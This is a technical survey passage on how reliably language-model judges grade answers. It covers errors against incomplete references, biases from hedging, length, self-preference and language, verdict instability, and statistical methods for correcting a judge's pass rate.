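In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), a judge accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that the official scoring had counted as errors on ST-VQA, a set of questions about pictures. If the judge was right, counting those answers as correct would raise the tested models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 percentage points.

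A judge can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but the reference alone doesn't show whether a different answer is also correct. Of the 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a judge that compared answers with the references and returned only pass or fail wrongly failed 66 and wrongly passed 5. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Without a reference, judges tend to make the opposite error and pass wrong answers.

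For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the outdated references name Cleveland, and the pass/fail judge gave the correct answer, "Columbus", a 0. For a question about where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the reference is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the judge failed "Melbourne". On 26 development answers that the dataset marked wrong but people considered correct, judges that received only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Judges that also received relevant facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

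### In-between verdicts are the least stable

A judge that is unsure about an unlisted answer may call it partly correct or decline to judge. Feng and colleagues ran four earlier versions of their grader twice on up to 427 answers. The verdicts least likely to recur in the second run included "cannot judge" and in-between verdicts such as "partial" and "coarser" (less precise than the reference). Verdicts of correct or incorrect recurred far more consistently, as did decisions about whether the model had attempted an answer.

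Between 79% and 89% of the answers that received "cannot judge" were correct. Each grader used this verdict on only 9 to 28 answers, so the percentages are rough, but counting "cannot judge" as a fail would probably penalise more correct answers than wrong ones. By contrast, when Yeom and colleagues checked unreadable verdicts, most of the answers were wrong. An evaluator should therefore record refusals to judge and technical failures separately.

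Haas and colleagues also looked for unstable verdicts by having the judge grade each answer ten times at a very high temperature. Its verdicts varied most on correct answers with extra information, approximately correct numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist, and vague refusals. In their revised prompt, they tell the judge to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference, and to grade an answer as not attempted if it lists several possibilities without choosing one.

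### How strict errors can reverse a comparison

Strict errors lower a model's measured accuracy and can also lead an evaluator to choose the worse of two methods. Feng and colleagues studied this effect on the choice between rules for adjusting a model's confidence. A language model can state its confidence, meaning how likely its answer is to be correct, but this figure is often too high or too low. Developers therefore try several adjustment rules and keep the one with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

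Suppose rule a gives an answer confidence p_a and rule b gives it p_b. If the label is ℓ, the difference between their squared errors is

(p_a − ℓ)² − (p_b − ℓ)² = p_a² − p_b² − 2ℓ(p_a − p_b)

Only the last term depends on the label. If a grader gives the answer a score s when the human label is Y, the grader's comparison of the two rules differs from the human one by

−2(p_a − p_b)(s − Y)

Averaging this over all the answers gives the total shift, and a negative value favours rule a. The effect of a grading error is proportional to the difference between the two confidences, so it is zero where they are equal. Wrongly failing a correct answer always helps the rule that was less confident in it.

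In one example from the study, raw confidence in a correct answer was 1.00, and an adjusted rule lowered it to 0.72. With the human label, the squared error is 0 for raw confidence and 0.08 for the adjusted rule, so raw confidence is better. Exact match marks the answer wrong, which raises the squared errors to 1 and 0.52 and makes the adjusted rule look better. The difference between the two errors (adjusted minus raw) shifts by −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56.

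In the pilot study, the researchers fitted and chose the rules using exact-match labels, then compared them with raw confidence on the 141 held-out answers. They later repeated the procedure on new questions. In the table, a negative difference means that the chosen rules beat raw confidence:

| Test | Difference with exact-match labels | Difference with human labels | 95% interval with human labels |
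|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 141 answers | −0.239 | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.166 |
| New questions, 144 answers | −0.121 | +0.017 | −0.031 to 0.060 |

In the pilot, the chosen rules look much better than raw confidence under exact match but are worse under human labels. The answers and confidences are the same in both columns, so the 48 misses account for the entire shift of 0.342. The chosen rules must have given those answers confidences about 0.50 lower than the raw ones, on average. That makes sense, because the researchers fitted the rules using exact match, which made the models look less accurate than they were.

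The reversal would have made a system too cautious. If the system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence would, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

The result is weaker on new questions, where the difference is in the same direction but the interval includes zero unless abstentions count as failures. The pilot shows that incomplete references can reverse a choice, but not that they usually do.

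### A grader that looks up the facts

Feng and colleagues' solution, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference and looks for other evidence when an answer doesn't match. A model is given the question without the candidate answer, so the answer can't influence the search. It writes up to three Wikipedia searches and then summarises the relevant passages in a short note.

The judge receives the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a form with a fixed set of options. It records whether the answer commits to one candidate, how that compares with the references and, if there is no match, whether the note supports it. If the answer differs from the references and the note doesn't settle the question, the judge uses its own knowledge. A program then assigns a score:

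| What the judge records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
| Same as a reference, or more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, note silent, judge believes the answer is correct | 0.75 |
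| The same, but judge is unsure | 0.5 |
| The same, but judge believes the answer is incorrect | 0 |

A false statement about what the question asks multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, which makes up 10% of the final score. For the Olympic question with a silent note, "Greece, in the 1890s" would get 0.85 before this adjustment and "Athens" would get 0.6, so FactForm penalises a missing year more than vagueness about both facts. An evaluator might reasonably prefer the opposite, but these two rows applied to only about 1% of the answers in the test. The results barely changed under 729 alternative sets of scores.

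The test used 998 new answers to general-knowledge questions, and people labelled 400 of them by looking up the facts. The lenient error below is the average score given to wrong answers, and the strict error is 1 minus the average score given to correct ones. The balanced error is the mean of the two.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
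| Judge with pass or fail | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Judge with five grades | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm has the lowest balanced error because it rejects far fewer correct answers. But it gives wrong answers nearly three times as much credit as the pass/fail judge does. On these figures, the pass/fail judge would have the lower average error per answer on any test where more than about 72% of the answers are wrong.

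Some of FactForm's lenient errors come from the note. One question is which number on the Beaufort wind scale corresponds to a gale. The reference is 8, but the note loosely described a gale as forces 8 and 9, so FactForm gave the answer "9" almost full marks. Other lenient errors come from wrong references, since a wrong answer that matches one usually gets full credit.

The facts account for much of the improvement. When the ordinary judges received the same notes, their balanced errors fell to between 0.095 and 0.097, closing about half the gap with FactForm. The advantage also depends on the judge model. The main test used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had a higher balanced error than the ordinary judges on the answers that every grader scored (0.071, compared with 0.050 to 0.051), but the differences were not statistically significant.

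Better grades also didn't clearly lead to better choices between confidence rules. On the new answers, FactForm's grades led to the same choice as those of most other graders, and that rule fell just short of the best one.

FactForm costs about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as an ordinary judge. The extra cost may be worthwhile when references are old or list only one of several correct answers. But on answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked correct, the pass/fail judge was more accurate, with a balanced error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. For a test with complete and current references, the cheaper judge is probably the better choice.

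## What besides correctness changes a verdict?

Even with a correct and complete reference, a verdict can depend on how confidently an answer states a fact, how long it is, which model wrote it and what language it is in. The wording of the judge's prompt matters too, and some verdicts change when the judge grades the same input again. To measure these effects, researchers must hold an answer's content fixed, because longer or more confident answers may also be right more often. Many of their experiments had judges compare answers, and the results don't always apply to a judge that marks one answer at a time.

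### Confident and hedged wording

In the workshop paper *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested whether a judge penalises hedges such as "I think" and "probably". They took 320 short factual questions and gave each a right and a wrong answer, each in an assertive and a hedged version. They did this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), which made 5,120 items. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, always had the reference answer.

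In a pilot with 80 items, the judge seemed to penalize hedging severely, accepting 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. When the researchers read the errors, they found that some of their sentence templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, so the judge could easily have misread the answers. After they repaired the templates, the judge was right on 99.8% of the items in the full test, and it accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

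The results were different when the judge had to choose the more correct of two answers:

| The two answers | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one correct, assertive one incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge could call a tie and usually did when both answers were wrong, but when both were right it almost always chose the assertive answer over the mildly hedged one. Confidence very rarely made it prefer a wrong answer to a right one. When the judge graded answers singly, mild hedging made no difference in this test.

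The study used one judge and very short answers, and the assertive versions probably looked more like the reference answer. EMBER, an earlier benchmark that Datta and Baitalik discuss, found a penalty for hedging in both kinds of grading, so other judges may well behave differently.

The pilot also shows that a test of bias can itself be faulty. It used only five questions, with 20 correct answers in each style, and the apparent penalty came from a difference of seven answers (19 accepted against 12). The final test still had a mistake in its answer key, which counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon. That question accounted for seven of the judge's ten remaining errors. Before reporting a bias, researchers should read the verdicts behind it and check that it appears across many questions and in every language. Native speakers should check any translated material.

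### Framing and length

A correct answer can also get a low score because of the text around it. Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that answers German questions about the world of a role-playing game. One question was which kind of dragon nests in a certain coastal mountain range. The system gave the reference answer, "Westwinddrache", and added a sentence introducing and quoting the source passage. The judge gave this answer 1 out of 5, and a person gave it 4.

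The judge was told to give a 1 to any answer that appeared to contradict the reference, and Hauck and colleagues suspect that the extra sentence triggered this rule. There were other cases like it. One of the researchers regraded 50 answers, including 17 that the judge had given a 1, and gave four of those 17 a 3 or a 4.

Longer answers also scored lower in this study. Answers with the top grade averaged 63 words, while those with low grades averaged up to 113. Hauck and colleagues call this direct evidence of a length bias, but the long answers may have deserved their low grades, since a system that can't find a fact may write more to make up for it.

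Longer answers often do better when the judge has no reference answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. This comparison doesn't hold content fixed, since a longer medical answer may be more complete, and completeness was one of the grading criteria.

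Some judges reward length itself when they compare answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with 50 pairs of answers in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12).

Length can also make a judge less accurate without biasing its verdicts in one direction. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets without references. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the datasets, including one where the judge decides whether a single answer is correct, but no common pattern held across all six.

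When a judge grades a single answer, whether length raises or lowers the grade probably depends on the instructions. A longer answer is likely to gain if the judge has to reward completeness, but it gives the judge more to mark down if unsupported details are penalised.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may really be the best. Ansari and colleagues separated the two by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows four of the eight:

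| Judge | Rank of its own answers, compared with other judges (places) | Score for its own answers, compared with other judges (0–5 scale) | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 higher | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 higher | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 higher | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 higher | +0.64 | 30.2% |

The three measures lead to different conclusions. GPT-5.6 Terra strongly favours its own answers in the rankings, but its scores don't show this, presumably because it is strict with everyone. Qwen 3.5 122B ranks its own answers below most others, but still higher than the other judges do. Claude Opus 5 moves its own answers up by 0.97 places, which is close to the most possible because the other judges already ranked them about second on average.

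The judges didn't know which model had written which answer, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, so hiding authorship does little to prevent it. The effect may be because a model writes the kind of answer it would also reward. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know whose rankings are closer to expert opinion.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect between related models. Judges from four families compared pairs of answers, none of which they had written themselves. A family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The simpler method of comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others was misleading. It gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. When judges were compared on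 the same answers, both families had a bias of 7.6 points.

Much of the self-preference in earlier studies may come from hard questions. If a judge can't solve a problem and picks between two answers at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, which can look like favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong or inferior answer with a similarly poor one from another model and measuring how much less often the judge chose it. On one set of chatbot questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave another model's. Gemma 2 9B gave its own a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than another model's, so a real preference remained. When the researchers repeated four earlier experiments with this control,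 the measured self-preference fell by about 90% on average, and roughly half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

The evidence for self-preference in grading single answers is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Gemma model that graded medical answers against lists of criteria overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong bias. The effect was comparatively small for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated selections made by models. Some seemed to favour their own, but the analysis found no significant self-preference after accounting for the selections' quality.

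None of these experiments tested short answers marked against a reference. The bias is probably smaller there, because the reference leaves less room for the judge's preferences to affect the verdict. Choosing a judge from outside the tested models' families is still a sensible precaution.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge from another company may still resemble the model it grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

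κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. c_exp is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3 = 5.3%, so c_exp is 0.413. If they choose the same option on 70 questions, κ_p is (0.70 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.49. Questions on which they choose different wrong options don't count as agreement. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that both narrowly prefer an option count as less alike than two that both assign it a high probability.

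Nine language models judged free-form answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. They gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (the remaining correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge). For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

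Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but shared mistakes could be a simpler explanation for much of it. A judge without a reference credits a model for mistakes they both make, and similar models share more of them. If this is the main cause, a correct reference should remove most of the effect, at least for judges that follow it. This is untested, because the experiment had no condition with references.

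### Grading in other languages

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review, warns that model judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Researchers have checked judges mostly in English. The review searched a large archive of language-processing research and found 650 papers that mention model judges, only 33 of which used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. It criticises these papers for inconsistent results, trusting the judges too much and relying on a single judge. It lists only one paper that combined verdicts from several judges.

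Fu and Liu, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five tasks in 25 languages. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two sets of verdicts. Like Cohen's kappa, it can be low simply because nearly every answer gets the same grade.

Differences in scoring between languages matter most when the evaluator uses a cut-off. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that judges' scores for single answers varied systematically with the language, even when the judges were good at picking the better of two answers. With the same cut-off for every language, the share of answers that passed varied greatly between languages. If a judge adds half a point to every answer in one language, comparisons within that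 language don't change, but more answers pass.

Datta and Baitalik's test suggests that short factual answers are much safer to grade across languages when the judge has a reference. Their judge accepted at least 99.69% of the correct answers in each of the four language varieties. But Hindi and Bengali have hundreds of millions of speakers, so this result may not extend to languages with much less training data.

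### The wording of the prompt

Advice on prompting one judge model may not apply to another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine prompting strategies with four judges in 27 languages. The judges graded single outputs from 1 to 5 on translation, summarisation, question answering and maths. Most of the outputs were human-written reference texts, which a good judge should have scored highly whatever the prompt.

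Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 points for Yoruba. The two Qwen judges' scores fell by 0.10 and 0.20. The average change across the four judges is only +0.05, so reporting just the average would suggest that translating the prompt makes almost no difference.

Some of Gemma's gain reflects a poor starting point. With the plain English prompt, it gave the question-answering outputs an average score of 2.29, far below the other judges' averages. Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad translations may explain some of the drops.

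In question answering, the choice of judge explained 25.1% of the variation in scores and the choice of strategy 5.9%. Another 24.7% came from the interaction between them, meaning a strategy's effect depended on the judge. An evaluator who switches judges therefore has to test the prompt again.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the verdict when the decision is close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare pairs of good answers to ten questions each, using an original prompt and a reworded one with the same meaning. The majority verdict over 20 runs changed in a quarter of the cases, or about five of the 20 pairings of judge and question. Some of those may have been near-ties that could have gone either way with the original prompt.

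### Different verdicts on the same answer

A verdict can change even when the answer, prompt and judge stay the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on identical comparisons at temperature zero. The least stable judge changed its verdicts dozens of times as often as the most stable. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services batch requests and distribute them between machines, but didn't test this.

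The table combines these results with others. The studies define a change differently, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Study | Judge and task | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two answers | 1 | 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority of 50 |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5, two answers | 0 | 0.13% changed |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro, two answers | 0 | 4.9% changed |
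| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5, two answers | 0 | 5% to 10% changed |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Jev, one answer, pass or fail | not given | 2.9% changed at least once in five runs |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Luna, one answer, several grades | not given | 11 of 82 (13.4%) changed on a second run |

Yagubyan's figure is high partly because of the study's design. The study used pairs of answers of similar quality and varied their order between runs, so some of the changes in verdict may be due to position rather than chance. The figure is also an average, and rates varied widely between questions. The median was only 4% to 6%, but about a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%.

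When a judge grades single answers, most changes in verdict also occur on borderline answers. Jev's verdict changed only when its average probability for a pass was between 0.4 and 0.6. On longer answers with finer grades, stability again varied by judge. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three models grade their 15 bar-exam answers three more times at temperature zero. Agreement between a model's own runs, measured by alpha, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

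These changes often have little effect on a model's overall score, because those that raise it roughly cancel those that lower it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top places in Ayyagari's rankings were the same in all ten runs, although some models in the middle swapped places. With the Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

### Why repeated grading doesn't remove bias

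An evaluator can reduce random variation by grading each answer several times. If a judge's score is the right score plus a constant bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent runs has a random error with standard deviation σ/√n. Four runs halve the typical random error and a hundred reduce it to a tenth, but averaging does not reduce the bias.

A majority vote over repeated runs favors the verdict the judge usually gives, even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose the answer "Athens" should fail because it lacks the year, and a judge wrongly passes it 30% of the time. A majority vote over 11 runs reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to about 8%. But if the judge passes it 70% of the time, the vote raises that chance to 92%. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough on average to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability, but this doesn't measure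 how often that majority was right.

To detect a consistent bias, the evaluator has to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, 55.4% of the verdicts switched to the other answer, and for the Gemma judge 78.8% did. If a judge's choices varied only by chance, at most half of them would switch, so position must have influenced these judges. Repeating the comparisons in the original order would not have revealed this.

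Adding other judges helps only if they don't share the bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy a response is had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Averaging the ratings of several such judges would give a steadier score, but it would still be much more closely tied to length than people's ratings are.

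## How can a judge be checked and its errors corrected?

An evaluator needs labels from outside the judge, because running the judge again can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Usually people label a sample of the answers the judge graded. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how often the judge errs and in which direction, and the evaluator can use this to correct the pass rate for the whole test.

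### Drawing the sample

A small random sample may contain few of the answers that judges get wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges marking content as accurate or inaccurate with the basic prompt were right 96.6% of the time overall, but only 61.8% of the time on ambiguous items. These items made up about 8% of the verdicts but accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. A random sample of 100 verdicts would contain only about three or four errors, too few to show a pattern.

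Labelling extra borderline answers, such as those graded 1 or 2 on a 0–3 scale, therefore makes sense. But error rates from such a sample don't describe the whole test. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Of its flags, 68% were right on 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones, compared with 87% on a balanced sample of 288.

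If the evaluator knows how the sample was drawn, weighting can fix this. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), for example, checked 50 outputs that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed. Suppose another evaluator does the same in a test where the judge passes 80% of all answers, and people agree with 45 verdicts in each group:

| | Labelled sample | Whole test, after weighting |
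|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, people agree | 45 | 72% |
| Judge passes, people disagree | 5 | 8% |
| Judge fails, people agree | 45 | 18% |
| Judge fails, people disagree | 5 | 2% |

The judge catches 45 of the 50 wrong answers in the sample (90%), but only 18 of every 26 in the whole test (69%).

### Labelling without seeing the verdicts

Seeing a judge's verdict before labelling an answer may bias people towards agreeing with it. For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), an annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's label, its reasoning or the name of the tested model. The researchers also shuffled the claims so that the annotator could infer nothing from their order.

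In *RobustMAD* (2026), by contrast, experts saw the judge's score and explanation and said whether they agreed. They agreed 93.8% of the time, but they may have accepted some scores that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. *RobustMAD* acknowledges that blind scoring reduces this risk, but describes it as too laborious when each answer needs five scores. Blind scoring takes less work when people only have to mark answers correct or incorrect.

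At least two people should label part of the sample, because when the judge disagrees with a single annotator, the annotator could be wrong. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the judge GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. The researchers think the judge was stricter on borderline claims, but one annotator's labels can't show whether the judge was too strict or the annotator too lenient.

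Human disagreement doesn't explain all of a judge's errors. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used four labels for what happens to a model's claim when a user disputes it. Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, and the paper suggests that the labels themselves cause much of the difficulty. But where both people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. After the researchers merged the four labels into two, the judge matched the people 85.2% of the time.

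Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often repeat one another's mistakes, so a second judge can't replace human checks. Crayton's two model raters agreed on 94 of 96 responses, but Crayton rightly says that neither rater's verdicts can be taken as the truth.

### Strict and lenient errors in a Korean legal test

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. The questions came from a government petition portal, and the official replies served as reference answers. The judge, GPT-4o, returned 1 if an answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers then rated GPT-4o's own answers:

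| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, but it made twelve strict errors (marking a correct answer wrong) for every lenient one (marking a wrong answer correct). As a result, it put the model's accuracy at 62.1% instead of 72.0%. A judge with the same agreement but equal numbers of strict and lenient errors would have got the accuracy exactly right.

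Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors either. The study's kappa of 0.88 measures agreement between the two people. Agreement between the judge and people is lower, at about 0.74 in the table.

Chae and colleagues found that the judge often failed answers that were more specific than a short official answer, and also failed some that were correct but lacked detail. In the lenient errors they describe, the judge passed generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

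### Correcting the pass rate

Two rates describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity (q₁) is the share of correct answers that it passes, here 61.2/72.0 = 0.85. Specificity (q₀) is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, here 27.1/28.0 = 0.968. The judge therefore fails 15% of correct answers (strict errors) and passes 3.2% of incorrect ones (lenient errors).

Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes a fraction q₁ of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so

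p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + 1 − q₀, and therefore

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the Korean figures, this is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589/0.818 = 0.72, which matches the accuracy according to people. This illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test the method, because both error rates came from the same sample. Testing it would mean estimating the error rates on some of the labelled answers and using them to predict the accuracy of the rest.

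Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct the match rate from a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. With these values, the formula lowers a raw match rate of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes one of 20%. When few pairs match, false matches make up much of the total even if the judge rarely makes them. The paper reports both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see how much the correction matters.

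The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is known as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. With the Korean judge's J of 0.818, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2. They recommend choosing judges by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, because ordinary accuracy can be higher for the worse judge. In one of their examples, 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of these and correctly cleared 85% of the others, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but a lower J (0.49 against 0.61).

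When J is close to zero, the judge's pass rate contains almost no information about the true pass rate, and the correction becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in automated customer transactions and reported none in one batch. No formula can recover the number of faults in that batch from a count of zero, so people would have to look for the faults themselves.

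### How certain is the corrected figure?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, use Rogan and Gladen's formula and calculate its uncertainty. If the judge grades n answers, and people label m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

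[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term in the brackets comes from the judged answers, and the other two come from the human labels. The published interval also includes a small adjustment for limited samples.

Suppose the Korean percentages came from 200 human-labelled answers, 144 correct and 56 incorrect, and the judge graded another 10,000. An interval based only on the judge's verdicts would run from about 61% to 63% and exclude the true 72%. The corrected interval would run from about 66% to 78%. Almost all of its width comes from the human labels, so grading more answers with the judge would hardly narrow it.

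The 200 labels alone would give an interval 12.4 points wide, and the corrected figure's interval is 11.5 points wide, so the 10,000 verdicts add very little. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected figure can even be less certain than one based on human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to have an advantage, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they assessed this way met their condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1 mini did on another set of comparisons.

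Another method, PPI++, makes better use of labels from a random sample of the same model's answers. It starts with the human pass rate in the sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's pass rate differs between the sample and the whole test:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in test − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. In the example, the best value is about 0.7, and the interval shrinks to about 8 points.

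PPI++ needs a labelled sample with the same mix of answers as the test. Rogan and Gladen's formula still works if the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This matters if an evaluator wants to reuse old labels or deliberately add wrong answers to the labelled sample.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels. The interval is approximately shortest when

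m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

They suggest first labelling about ten correct and ten incorrect answers to get rough error rates. With the Korean figures, the ratio is 0.28, so an evaluator with 200 labels would use 156 on correct answers and 44 on incorrect ones. But nobody knows which answers are correct before labelling them. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict instead would distort the error rates, as in the weighting example above, unless the evaluator corrects for this.

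In simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers, the corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy where the errors cancelled out. The correction had mixed results when used to rank six models on Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the comparisons used to measure error rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the correct order in 100 trials, while the corrected scores did in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the correct order in 86 trials and the corrected scores in only 46. The correction helped GPT-4.1 only when 40% of the comparisons were used to measure its errors.

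### Four grades

On a four-point scale, the comparison becomes a four-by-four table. Suppose people and a judge both grade 100 answers from model X:

| | People: 0 | People: 1 | People: 2 | People: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Judge: 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Judge: 2 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 8 | 27 |
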